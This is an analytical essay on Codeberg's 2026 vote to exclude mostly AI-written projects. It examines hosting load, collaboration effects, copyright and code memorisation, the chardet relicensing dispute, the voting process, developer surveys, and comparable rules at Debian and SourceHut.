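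The outages support part of Codeberg's case because they show that heavy use by some projects can cause problems for all of them. In *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development*, Celenza (2026) warned that growth in writes (operations that add or change data) can strain systems that every repository depends on. A developer who has never used an agent may be unable to publish a release because other people's agents are overloading those systems.

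GitHub reported that, among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file for agents had on average eight times as many commits as those without one. If one in ten new repositories had such a file, they would account for 47 per cent of the commits to new repositories. A fairly small number of projects could therefore create a large part of the work for a host like Codeberg.

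But EconoTimes cautioned that the comparison doesn't show the configuration caused the difference. People who write instructions for an agent probably have serious plans for the project, while many new repositories without such instructions may be exercises or abandoned attempts. The number of commits is also only a rough measure of the resources a project uses. A hundred small corrections to a text file take up almost no space, but one commit can trigger an hour of builds or add a large video.

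The load on a host probably depends more on how people use AI than on how much of the code it writes. An earlier study of 170,000 developers estimated that AI was writing about 30 per cent of Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. Developers who adopted it made only 3.6 per cent more contributions per quarter. At that time, most AI tools suggested code to a person who was still doing the work. The load on GitHub rose much faster once agents could carry out whole tasks and run the tests themselves. A developer who asks an LLM for one function at a time could therefore end up with a mostly AI-written program that uses no more of Codeberg's resources than a hand-written one, but the clause would still forbid it.

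It is also unclear how closely Codeberg resembles GitHub. Microsoft promotes agents on GitHub, and GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, many of which belong to companies. Codeberg attracts people who want to get away from Copilot. Counting agent instruction files would be an easy way to start comparing the two. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) used GitHub's code search to count files called AGENTS.md in public repositories, excluding forks and archived projects. The number grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026. Part of that growth may come from different agents adopting the same file name, but a similar search on Codeberg would at least show whether agents had become common there.

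### A model of open source when agents do the reading

Codeberg also claims that AI-built software weakens collaboration, which would matter even if hosting were free. In its report on the ban, the site Hackaday said recent studies supported this claim. One relevant study, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), uses a mathematical model to examine what would happen if people used free software through AI agents instead of directly.

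In the model, a developer has to build a package, a piece of software that other people can use or build on, before finding out how good it is. Sharing the package takes extra work, because the developer has to document and maintain it, so the developer shares it only if the rewards are large enough. Those rewards depend on how people use the package. Someone who reads the documentation or reports a bug may help the developer gain a reputation, a job or a customer, but someone whose agent installs the package brings the developer nothing.

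The share of use that goes through agents, *v*, depends on how well agents work:

*v* = *ζ*^*θ* / (1 + *ζ*^*θ*)

Here *ζ* is the productivity of using a package through an agent compared with using it directly, and *θ* measures how readily people switch between the two. Koren and colleagues set *θ* at 3 or 4. With *θ* at 3, agents account for half of all use when both ways are equally productive, and 77 per cent when agents are 50 per cent more productive. A modest improvement in AI can therefore quickly change how people use packages.

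As *v* rises, the developer's reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of what it was. Agents also encourage developers by making it cheaper to build new packages out of old ones. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In the case Koren and colleagues work through, agents account for 70 per cent of use. Building a package becomes about 12 per cent cheaper, but the reward per user falls by 70 per cent. As many developers would keep building packages only if the reward fell by no more than about 11 per cent. Under their formulas, the same settings result in 70 per cent fewer shared packages, and users end up about 36 per cent worse off, even though each remaining package is easier to use.

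Codeberg's photographer problem fits this model well. A photographer who asks an agent for a new program to sort pictures still uses existing packages, because the agent builds the program from them. But since the agent does the building, the people who maintain those packages never hear from the photographer, whether or not the photographer uploads the program to Codeberg.

The model is therefore weak support for the clause. Koren and colleagues also considered a case in which developers use AI to write software but users still deal with projects directly, and found that more developers build packages and average quality goes up. The harm in the model comes from users going through agents rather than dealing with maintainers directly, which can happen just as easily to a hand-written project on Codeberg. The clause restricts AI-written projects, including those whose users read the documentation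 and report bugs.

The model also can't show whether people will stop working together, because it treats each package's developers as a single decision-maker. The size of the predicted decline depends on the assumption that maintainers earn nothing from people who use their software through agents. Some maintainers write software for their own use or for pleasure, and might carry on with fewer visitors. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with the maintainers whose packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. They also recommend more grants and sponsorship, and they don't want to slow the adoption of AI.

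### Evidence from real projects

Some evidence supports the assumption that people deal with projects and each other less directly. Koren and colleagues cite a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which found that access to ChatGPT reduced activity by about 25 per cent within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to it. They also describe Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, whose creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, although more people than ever were using the toolkit.

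Tailwind is a clear example of a project gaining users while losing visitors to its site, but it is only one project, and it depended on selling things to those visitors. The Stack Overflow study is more systematic, but volunteers may be glad to have an LLM correctly answer a question they have already answered fifty times. Losing a useful bug report or a future maintainer is more serious, and a fall in the number of questions doesn't show how often that happens.

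Some evidence also suggests that AI creates extra work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that 20 per cent of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI slop. Volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Removing AI-built projects from Codeberg wouldn't relieve this serious burden, because people can send false reports without hosting anything there. Codeberg's warning to users who send AI-written contributions to projects that forbid them addresses the problem more directly.

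AI-built projects may also be hard for other people to join. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes software teams in industry where a single request to "fix this" could rewrite large parts of a program before the people responsible for its design or testing had seen the previous version. Repeated rewriting also tended to duplicate code and break the connections between parts of the program. Outside volunteers would have the same trouble keeping up, and they are unlikely to come back if an agent replaces half of a program they have just spent a weekend learning.

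These were companies rather than free-software projects, and the account is qualitative, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The teams still found vibe-coding useful for prototypes and internal tools. The problem comes from changing code faster than people can read it, not from AI having written it. A maintainer who lets an agent write most of the code but accepts only small, well-explained changes could avoid much of the problem.

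### How many projects had users before

Codeberg's complaint about projects without users should be compared with how many free software projects had users before LLMs. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.32 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories, fewer than one in ten, had ever received a star, which users give to projects they like or want to remember. The proportion was similar in GHTorrent, an archive of GitHub activity whose data largely predate coding agents, where 1.28 million of 13.4 million JavaScript repositories had a star. In a separate index of JavaScript software, 392,828 projects had ever been used by another project.

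Stars measure attention, and a project with a thousand stars may still depend on a single maintainer. These figures therefore can't show how common solo maintainers were, but they do show that most public code never attracted much interest. This supports マリウス, who objected to Codeberg treating the lack of a community as peculiar to vibe-coders.

It doesn't refute Codeberg's complaint about resources, though. A student's abandoned exercise from 2016 might contain twelve files and have no automated builds, so hosting it takes almost no resources. An AI agent can produce a similarly unwanted program with thousands of files and builds for five operating systems. If AI has increased both the number of unused projects and the resources each one takes, hosts have a new problem even if the share of projects without users has hardly changed.

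### What Codeberg could measure

The most useful evidence would be the storage and CI/CD time that each project uses, split by how people wrote the code. Codeberg's administrators could collect it without a reliable AI detector by taking a random sample of projects, looking for AI agents' signatures and instruction files, and asking the owners how they had worked. They would need to compare projects of similar age, with similar numbers of contributors and users, to avoid mistaking the effect of age or size for the effect of AI.

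They should also look separately at the heaviest projects. Suppose 100 projects account for half of Codeberg's CI/CD time. If agents wrote most of the code in 80 of them, a rule about AI would at least target the right group. If agents wrote most of the code in only 15, Codeberg could save much more by limiting everyone's builds. Even in the first case, such a limit might catch the same 80 projects.

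Collaboration would take longer to measure. Researchers could follow developers from before they started using agents and count how often they reported bugs or sent useful patches to other people's projects, compared with similar developers who didn't use agents. They could also follow AI-built and hand-written projects of the same age for a year or two and record which ones still had a maintainer, had gained a second contributor or become part of other software. If AI-built projects did worse only when nobody understood the code, a rule requiring a responsible maintainer would suit Codeberg's aims better than one based on who wrote most of the code.

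## Whether the copyright reason holds

The clause's first reason for excluding mostly AI-written projects is their "unclear copyright status". This could mean that nobody owns the code, so its licence would have no effect, or that the code copies somebody else's work. The law is unsettled in both cases, but only copying threatens people's freedom to use what Codeberg hosts.

### Who owns code that an agent wrote

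Under EU law, which German courts apply, copyright protects a program that is its author's own intellectual creation. The author must have made free and creative choices that reflect their personality. If technical needs or rules dictated the result, the author had no room for such choices.

AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a ruling by Munich's local court, applies this test to AI output. A man who had made three logos with AI sued an acquaintance for copying them. The court accepted that a person can hold copyright in AI output, and that changes made during or after prompting can count as creative contribution, but only if that contribution dominates the result.

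The man lost on all three logos. One of his prompts was 1,700 characters long, but it left the creative decisions to the AI, and the court compared it to a written commission for a human designer. He refined another logo over several rounds, but mostly by correcting mistakes or making general requests. Choosing one of four suggestions wasn't enough either. The court gave no credit for time or effort.

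The ruling came from a low-level court and concerned a logo, not a program. If other courts treat code the same way, a developer who asks an agent for "a program that catalogues books" will own no copyright in the result, while one who plans the program's structure in detail and rewrites much of the output will have a far better claim. Many cases in between will be hard to decide, because developers mostly tell agents what a program should do, and a functional requirement is not a creative choice. The court also made the man prove his creative contribution, which a developer without drafts or records might struggle to do.

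American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an applicant tried to register an image that he said an AI had created on its own. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) also covers works to which a person has contributed. According to the summary in the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance*, nobody can hold copyright in purely AI-generated output, but a person who creatively selects, arranges or modifies it may have a claim.

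*Allen v. Perlmutter* should show whether extensive prompting can make someone the author of an AI-generated image. Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce an image, and the Copyright Office still refused to register it. In a January court brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) argued that providing ideas and choosing among outputs did not make him the author, however much effort he put in. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September 2026, but none seems to have appeared. In March, another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), noted that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office had drawn a clear line on how much human contribution copyright requires.

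### What a licence is worth without an owner

Suppose an agent writes a music player from a short request, the developer releases it under the GPL, and a court decides that nobody owns it. A company could then improve the player, sell the new version and keep its changes secret. The GPL's conditions bind only people who need permission to use the code, and the company wouldn't need any.

Everyone else could still use, study, change and share the original player. The licence gives them permission if the developer owns the code, and they don't need permission if nobody owns it. Doubt about who owns the code therefore doesn't take away any of the freedoms that Codeberg's licence rule is meant to guarantee. Codeberg also accepts projects under permissive licences such as MIT, which already let a company sell a closed version.

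People may contribute to a copyleft project, such as one under the GPL, because they expect others to share improvements in return, and they would be right to feel misled if nobody could enforce that. This is a good reason to warn contributors. But the clause treats GPL and MIT projects alike, and the same concern is a poor reason to exclude a project under the MIT licence, which doesn't require anyone to share improvements.

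In *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a thread on a Haskell forum, one developer asked whether contributors might become liable for defects if part of a program had no copyright. Free licences usually disclaim liability, but it is unclear how much the disclaimer protects contributors if nobody needs the licence to use the code.

In a mixed project, the person keeps the copyright in what they wrote. In the earlier example, the developer wrote 7,000 of the book-cataloguing program's 22,000 lines, and those remain under the chosen licence whatever the courts decide about the agent's 15,000. A company that wanted to avoid the GPL would have to separate the agent's lines from the developer's, which is difficult if they are in the same files. The developer may also have rights in the agent's lines that they creatively reworked, and in how they selected and arranged the rest.

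A program that is 68 per cent AI-written but heavily edited could therefore have stronger copyright protection than one that is 40 per cent AI-written, if the AI-written part of the second is a separate component that nobody has changed. In *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law*, a commenter thought the word "mostly" in Codeberg's ban was meant to secure enough human input for copyright. The Munich ruling partly supports this reading, since the court also asked whether the human contribution dominated. But the court was judging creative choices, which a line count doesn't measure.

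### How often models copy

In 2024, researchers using a benchmark called LiCoEval found that between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent of the code from leading models, now long out of date, was strikingly similar to existing open-source code.

A newer paper, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), also tested for copies that a model had reworded. The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models, gave each model the beginning of a function and some of the code before it, and let the model write the rest. They repeated this with a version of the model that had not yet been trained on that data. They counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one didn't, which helped to exclude code that a model could have worked out for itself.

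The models reproduced 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of the functions almost word for word. To find reworded copies, a coding agent ran the original function and the model's version on the same inputs and compared the results. Another 0.3 to 3.4 per cent behaved the same way in at least 80 per cent of these tests, though text comparison had missed them. The larger of two related models memorised 20 to 70 per cent more of this logic than the smaller one.

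These rates probably overstate copying in everyday use, because developers rarely begin with the exact opening of someone else's function. The researchers also chose functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect. Copyright protects the way a program is written rather than what it does, so a reworded copy may not infringe. However, the study did not cover Claude or Codex, the two tools named in the clause.

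Even a low rate of copying matters in a large program. If a model copied one function in 500, a project with 1,000 AI-written functions would contain two copied functions on average. The risk depends on the amount of AI-written code, not its share of the project. A 100,000-line program that is 20 per cent AI-written contains ten times as much AI-written code as a 2,000-line script written entirely by Claude, but the clause forbids only the script.

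The most relevant recent rulings are about lyrics and news articles. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and makes another when it outputs them to a user. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* adds that this holds even though the model stores the words only as probabilities. According to the law firm Härting, the ruling was not final and OpenAI announced an appeal. Härting also warned that companies using AI could face claims too.

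The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In November 2026, one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave an opinion in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot and a Hungarian publisher's articles. He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on those articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He still discusses training in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) and accepts that it involves making copies.

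If courts applied the GEMA reasoning to code, a recognisable copy of a protected function could infringe copyright whether or not AI wrote the rest of the project. The developer and anyone who reused the function would bear most of the risk. EU law generally protects a host from liability for users' files until it learns of a problem, so Codeberg could usually deal with a copied function by removing it after a complaint.

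### Rewriting chardet

The best-known dispute over the "license laundering" that Codeberg complained about concerns chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a less restrictive version of the GPL. Dan Blanchard, its longtime maintainer, wanted a permissive licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library.

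In March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, after Claude had rewritten the whole library. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) estimates that the rewrite took about five days. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had seen plenty of the original code. In a traditional "clean room" rewrite, one team studies the old program and describes what it does, and another team that has never seen the code writes the new one.

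Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. He said he had started with an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and reviewed every part of the result. JPlag, a tool that looks for shared sequences of code, found at most 1.29 per cent similarity with the previous release. But Corbet (2026) reported in *The relicensing of chardet* that Claude did look at the LGPL source at one point, and that its training data surely included earlier versions. Corbet also pointed out that a translation into another programming language would score low too, though most people would still consider it derived from the original.

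A low similarity score is weak evidence that a rewrite is independent of the original. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, gave coding agents the original code of six copyleft projects and had them rewrite it. Of 54 rewrites with a new structure, 42 scored below 25 per cent and six below 5 per cent. The scores also varied widely by chance. Three attempts by Claude at the same project, with the same prompt, scored 48, 2 and 39 per cent. Someone who wanted a rewrite to look independent could run the agent several times and publish the version with the lowest score.

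Unrelated programs in the study scored up to 10.5 per cent against each other, so chardet's score of 1.29 per cent is compatible with either side's account. Moumoula and colleagues concluded that records of the prompts, the logs and the files available to the agent are better evidence than the finished code.

The release of chardet 7.0.0 may not have broken any rule. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis so far for requiring that licence on 7.0.0 because, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in it. If he is right, the duty to share changes was removed legally. That would hardly reassure supporters of copyleft, because they could not challenge the removal as a licence violation.

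The clause is poorly suited to this problem. Blanchard says he did not write chardet 7.0.0 by hand, so moving it to Codeberg would violate the clause, but the project's 20-year history would probably protect it under the informal guidelines. A developer could also have an agent rewrite one small GPL component and add the result to a large hand-written MIT project without breaking the clause. Yet the clause forbids a new AI-written program even if its author wants to release it under the GPL.

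### Apache's checks

The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit that supports many free-software projects, accepts AI-written code but makes contributors responsible for checking it. They must read the AI tool's terms to make sure they have sufficient rights in the output and that the terms don't restrict what others may do with it. They must also be reasonably certain that the output contains no third-party material, or that they have permission to use any that it does contain.

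The Apache Software Foundation's draft *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use* warns that the same product may have different terms for free and paid plans. A companion draft, *Generative AI Tool Terms*, adds that a vendor's promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims doesn't mean the output is safe to contribute.

Checking the output is harder. The foundation recommends tools that flag similarities to their training data, or scanners that search for known open-source code, but admits they can't always provide enough certainty. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes one such tool, an extension for Copilot that searches the web for similar code and looks up its licence. Scanners that compare text would miss many of the reworded functions that Meeus and colleagues found.

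The Apache Software Foundation's guidance of June 2023 suggested that a prompt might be enough to give a person copyright in part of the output, but the version of August 2026 says that prompts alone generally aren't enough. Apache's *Policy recommendations* says that a lack of copyright doesn't by itself rule out a contribution. Accepting such work does Apache little harm, because its permissive licence doesn't require anyone to share changes. However, contributors must still declare that their work is their "original creation", which is hard to say of a patch that an agent wrote from one prompt.

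Apache can also rely on maintainers to review contributions, whereas Codeberg doesn't review projects before people upload them. But Codeberg could require uploaders to make the same checks and to name the tools they used.

### Harmful code

The clause's second reason, that AI-written projects lack safeguards against harmful code, describes a real danger. LLMs sometimes tell a program to install a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker notices the invented name and publishes a malicious package under it, anyone who installs the program may install the malware too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models in April, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that this was still a threat.

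A single invented package name is enough to cause trouble, so a project that is 5 per cent AI-written can have the same problem as one that is entirely AI-written. A developer can prevent it by checking every package before adding it. Hand-written projects also need safeguards, as the xz backdoor showed.

### Threshold, ban or disclosure

These reasons give little support to setting the threshold at "mostly" AI-generated. The best argument for it is that a copyleft licence is nearly meaningless if the project contains almost no human creative work. That would justify a rule for copyleft projects based on human authorship, which is different from the share of AI-written lines. Codeberg could also defend the threshold as a simple way to limit how much legally doubtful code it hosts, but large projects can add plenty of such code without reaching it.

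A total ban would fit the copying and security risks better, since even the first piece of AI-written code carries both. But people copy code and make security mistakes too, and neither LiCoEval nor Meeus and colleagues measured whether developers using AI copy more often than those who don't. Without that comparison, a total ban on copyright grounds seems excessive.

Disclosure combined with checks like Apache's best fits the copyright concern. If a project says which parts an agent wrote and which tool it used, people who care about copyleft can decide whether to contribute, and anyone who finds a copied function knows which other code to check. Session records would also help in a dispute like the one over chardet. Disclosure can't remove a copied function or make a careless developer read the code, and it depends on honesty, which the current clause discourages.

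## Whom the vote speaks for

Supporters of the clause can point out that it passed by a wide margin. Critics reply that most of the people who must follow the rule had no say in it. Ronacher argued that a vote doesn't make a decision good. A vote can still show what a group wants, but accounts differ on which group this one represented.

### A majority of the voters

The 358 votes in favour were 71 per cent of the votes for or against. Codeberg did not announce how many members could vote, but it put turnout at around 50 per cent. Since 516 people voted, the association must have had about 1,030 "active members", its term for individual members with a vote.

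| Group | Size | The 358 yes votes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for or against | 502 | 71 per cent |
| All ballots, including abstentions | 516 | 69 per cent |
| Active members in July 2026 (estimate) | About 1,030 | About 35 per cent |
| Paying members of every kind in May 2026 | 1,691 | 21 per cent |
| User accounts in late 2025 | Just over 200,000 | About 0.2 per cent |

The estimate is rough because Codeberg gave only an approximate turnout. The yes votes came from 31 per cent of active members if turnout was 45 per cent, and from 38 per cent if it was 55 per cent.

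Most active members did not vote for the ban, but only about 14 per cent voted against it. Opponents needed about 215 more votes to defeat the proposal, or some 42 per cent of the members who did not vote, assuming the rest still stayed away. If every member had voted, about 71 per cent of those who stayed away would have had to oppose it. Both scenarios seem unlikely, because members who strongly disliked the ban had good reason to vote.

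### How the members decided

Codeberg says that members discuss proposals live at the assembly and vote on them later. A voting member who described the process on Hacker News didn't think it amounted to a discussion. Each proposal had a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. The text was already final, so members could ask what it meant but not change it.

The member found this "pretty useless" compared with commenting on the proposal in Codeberg's public tracker, which allowed structured discussion. Going by マリウス's dates, people had only about nine days to comment there before the ballot opened. The member also didn't know how many people had attended the meeting and how many "just got the email 'Wanna ban AI? Vote now!'"

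That was a joke. When another commenter asked whether it was the real subject line, someone replied by quoting the email. It announced a new poll, with a link to the proposed changes and a question about whether the member agreed to them. Each voter received a token, and according to the email, the system would only add to a count and would not record who had voted which way. As the person who replied remembered it, the voting page quoted the amendment and let people agree, disagree or abstain.

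The email seems fair, except that the poll's title, "Disallow vibe-coded projects", describes a narrower ban than the clause does. Anyone who read the amendment could notice this, but a member who relied on the title may not have meant to exclude careful users of AI.

Members also had only one text to vote on. Someone who preferred to limit everyone's CI/CD use could only accept the clause, reject it or abstain. The result shows that most voters preferred the clause to having no rule on AI, but some may have preferred a different rule.

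After the result became public, other users asked questions on the tracker. According to the voting member, Codeberg then closed the discussion and sent people to a chat room. The member didn't join, since nobody could change the decision before the next year's vote.

In the tracker discussion of the cryptocurrency rule, which traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces, a user suggested clearer wording. The proposal's author replied that the text could no longer be changed because it had gone out for a vote, but that the Presidium or the Board could make "small clarifications" afterwards. The Presidium or the Board might therefore be able to explain what "mostly" means without waiting for another assembly, if members accept that as a small clarification.

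The same discussion shows why a moderator might want to close such a thread. Some users asked sensible questions, such as whether a definition of "cryptocurrency-related" existed, while others accused Codeberg of incompetence and hatred. One user, who was not a member and had doubts about the rule, suggested locking the thread to prevent a flame war. Another answered that "the elites have spoken". Both reactions are understandable, because the thread was going badly but was also the first chance many participants had to comment.

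### Users who found out afterwards

マリウス learned of the new rules from a banner on the site the day they were settled, and would have liked to see one while Codeberg was still deciding, with a link to a discussion or at least a poll. マリウス still admitted that an assembly vote was "more process than most platforms bother with".

Codeberg had consulted more widely before. In its letter of late 2025, it described long discussions with members and the wider community before the assembly changed the licence rules. It had also emailed every user about a new privacy policy that autumn. The email didn't ask for their opinion, but it showed that Codeberg could reach them directly. Early notice matters more for the AI clause, which can force a developer to find another host, than it did for the licence change, which mainly allowed people to host more.

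Some users didn't know who had voted. One person in the cryptocurrency thread thought anyone could vote and blamed the result on "some random people". Codeberg's letter adds to the confusion by describing the annual assembly as a guarantee that the association's affairs are "in the hands of its users", which is true only of users who have joined and chosen a membership with voting rights.

Anyone who wants a vote can apply for one. Active membership costs at least €24 a year, according to Codeberg's membership page, and *Codeberg* (Laoutaris, 2025) mentions a discounted rate. Supporting membership has the same minimum fee but no vote, so voting rights cost nothing extra. Codeberg intends active membership for people who contribute to free software, and supporting membership for those with little time. Companies pay at least €100 and cannot vote, though their employees can join as individuals.

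This reply is useful to anyone who wants to influence the next decision. GitHub's users can't buy a vote, and a commenter on Hacker News credited Codeberg with at least trying to involve its community, unlike large centralized platforms. But the reply doesn't help people who were surprised in July, since they could hardly have joined in time for a ballot they hadn't heard about. Most people also choose a host to store their code, and don't expect to have to follow an association's business to protect it.

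Members have a stronger claim to decide than their small number suggests, because they help pay for the drives and the staff, while an account is free. If the question is how to spend donations, it makes sense to ask the donors, although many of them are supporting members, who had no vote either. But paying for a service doesn't give anyone special knowledge of what its other users want.

Codeberg had roughly 200 accounts for every active member. That ratio somewhat overstates how far users outnumber members, because people abandon accounts, open second ones, or sign up to report a single bug. Still, active users could easily outnumber the voters many times over.

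Nobody knows how Codeberg users who aren't members would have voted. Users who left GitHub to escape Copilot might have supported the ban even more strongly than the members did, while those who only wanted a reliable forge might have rejected it. A non-binding poll like the one マリウス wanted would have given Codeberg some idea. Codeberg could have limited the poll to people who already had projects on the site, to keep outsiders from creating accounts just to vote.

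### Holwerda's two claims

In the headline of his OSnews article, Holwerda attributes the result to Codeberg's "programmer user base". He correctly identifies the voters as members in the opening paragraph, but claims that "over 70% of Codeberg members" voted for the ban. The ban received over 70% of the yes and no votes. The share of members who voted for it was about half as large, even counting only those who could vote.

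Other reporters used the vaguer word "community". Bada (2026), in *L'anti-GitHub européen dit non au code écrit par Claude et Codex*, reported that Codeberg's "communauté" had voted 71 per cent in favour, and It's FOSS wrote that the rule had "Community Backing". People often call an association's members its community, but readers who knew Codeberg only as a website would probably have taken the word to mean all its users.

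Holwerda's second claim is that 70 to 80 per cent of people are against AI, so programmers naturally are too. The article does not give the question, sample or date of any poll. It links the figure to a Futurism report, apparently about a poll on whether people hate AI more than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. A poll like that might measure how people feel about AI in general, but it couldn't show whether they would want a code host to exclude a program that Claude wrote.

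Alfman, the OSnews reader who accepted the rule but defended AI assistants, objected to reducing opinions about AI to one number. In Alfman's view, most people like assistants that answer questions and find bugs, but dislike spam, slop videos and data centres near their homes. Someone who holds all these views has no good answer when asked whether AI is good or bad. Alfman cited no polls either, but the objection doesn't depend on how many people hold each view.

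Holwerda also had no need to guess about programmers from polls of the general public, because several organisations survey programmers directly.

### What developers say about AI

The largest of these surveys, Stack Overflow's annual one, received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries (Stack Overflow, 2025). In it, 84 per cent of developers used AI tools in their work or planned to (Tech Brew, 2025), and 60 per cent viewed them favourably. That is nearly the reverse of Holwerda's figure. But favourable views had fallen from about 70 per cent a year earlier, and the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy had risen from 31 to 46 per cent. Only 33 per cent trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

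Use has grown a lot since then. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that in a smaller survey in April 2026, 37 per cent of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14 per cent in 2025. Among developers, the figure was 40 per cent. The question covered all work, "development or otherwise", so these figures may include people who used agents only for other tasks, such as sorting email.

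Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that a lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI, holding back 47 per cent of weekly users and 38 per cent of daily users. These figures aren't comparable with the 2025 figures on accuracy because the question was about learning.

The survey closest to the wording of Codeberg's clause is State of AI 2026, which 7,258 web developers answered. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reported that AI generated 56 per cent of their code on average, up from about 28 per cent in 2025. A developer who matched that average on a new project would break the clause. But individual shares could vary widely. For example, the average would be 56 per cent if half the respondents had an agent write 90 per cent of their code and the rest 22 per cent.

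These results may not represent programmers in general. Frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see its annual survey, as Our World in Data points out. The survey's wording also changed in 2026, from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work", so comparing the new figures with older ones is risky. State of AI was an open survey, so developers who care about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Even so, these biases would have to be enormous if most programmers actually refused to use AI.

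### Using a tool and rejecting its output

A developer can use an agent every day and still vote for Codeberg's clause, because the clause allows AI to write up to half of a project. Some developers may also have to use agents at work but wouldn't choose to use them on a volunteer project.

Using the tools can also make people more cautious about other people's output. A developer who has often caught Claude making plausible mistakes knows how much checking its code needs, and may doubt that strangers do it. Many useful programs also aren't worth sharing. One commenter on Hacker News keeps a private forge at home for "all the junk that really doesn't belong on someone else's hardware". A developer could feel the same way about a script an agent wrote for them in an afternoon.

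The volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of Linux, held a vote in August 2026 that separated these views better than Codeberg's did. The vote was open to 1,045 developers, almost the same as the estimated number of active Codeberg members, and at least 409 developers voted. They ranked eight proposals on AI-assisted contributions, along with "none of the above".

In Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the strictest proposal, a ban on any contribution made with the help of an LLM, lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. Its author had listed Codeberg's decision among the sources. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits the tools and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. Voters preferred it to the ban by 287 to 115.

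Another proposal, "Debian is created by humans", would have let developers use AI for research, analysis and criticism but barred them from including its output in their contributions. Its supporters argued that the person using the AI saves time while others do the extra checking. The proposal beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost to the winner by 251 to 139. A slim majority would therefore accept a rule that distinguishes using AI from submitting its output, though most voters preferred a more permissive one.

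Debian's developers were deciding what they could contribute, not what a host should store. Even the strictest proposal exempted outside software that Debian distributes, so someone could consistently have voted for responsible use at Debian and for the clause at Codeberg. But it is hard to believe that free-software programmers as a group reject AI when another group of them, about as large as Codeberg's electorate, voted against a ban five weeks later.

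## Other places to draw the line

Codeberg's members could vote only for or against one text. Other forges and projects have chosen different rules, and critics of the clause have proposed others. Some of these rules are stricter than Codeberg's, and some would work without anyone asking how a developer wrote the code.

### SourceHut's total ban

SourceHut is a smaller forge whose users exchange many of their patches by email. Its staff had been considering limits on LLMs for some time when Codeberg announced its rule. They discussed the idea with users in August 2026, and on the 27th they announced a ban that would apply to new projects from 10 September. SourceHut reported broad support for restrictions, although some users argued against them. The staff made the final decision without a user vote, but users could object beforehand, as マリウス had wanted at Codeberg.

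The new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs and other generative AI. There is no threshold, so a single AI-written function, bug report or email breaks the rule. The phrase "facilitates the use of" also excludes hand-written software that has AI features or helps people run LLMs. Sakkinen therefore could not host Puu OS there, even though Codeberg's clause allows it.

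The word "original" allows copies of big projects that have looser rules. A Linux developer can keep a personal copy of the kernel on SourceHut and prepare patches there, even though other parts of the kernel contain AI-assisted code, but the Linux project could not use the site as its main host. SourceHut discourages developers from using an LLM privately to review their work, answer questions or look for security holes, but allows it as long as they then write the code themselves.

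SourceHut's moderators can't tell whether an LLM helped write a project any better than Codeberg's can. But developers nearly always know whether they used one, while many couldn't calculate what share of their code an agent wrote. A total ban therefore suits an honour system better than a ban based on that share, and SourceHut intends to rely on honesty. Its staff already take people at their word when they ask for a free account because they can't afford to pay. They won't scan projects or look for hidden AI use, but they will suspend anyone they discover has lied about it.

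SourceHut lets projects that used AI before its ban stay if they adopt a matching policy for future work, and it promises to act against users who shame or harass those projects' developers. Projects that want to keep using AI must plan to leave, but they have no fixed deadline, and the staff offer to help them move. Codeberg's clause contains no such provision for existing projects.

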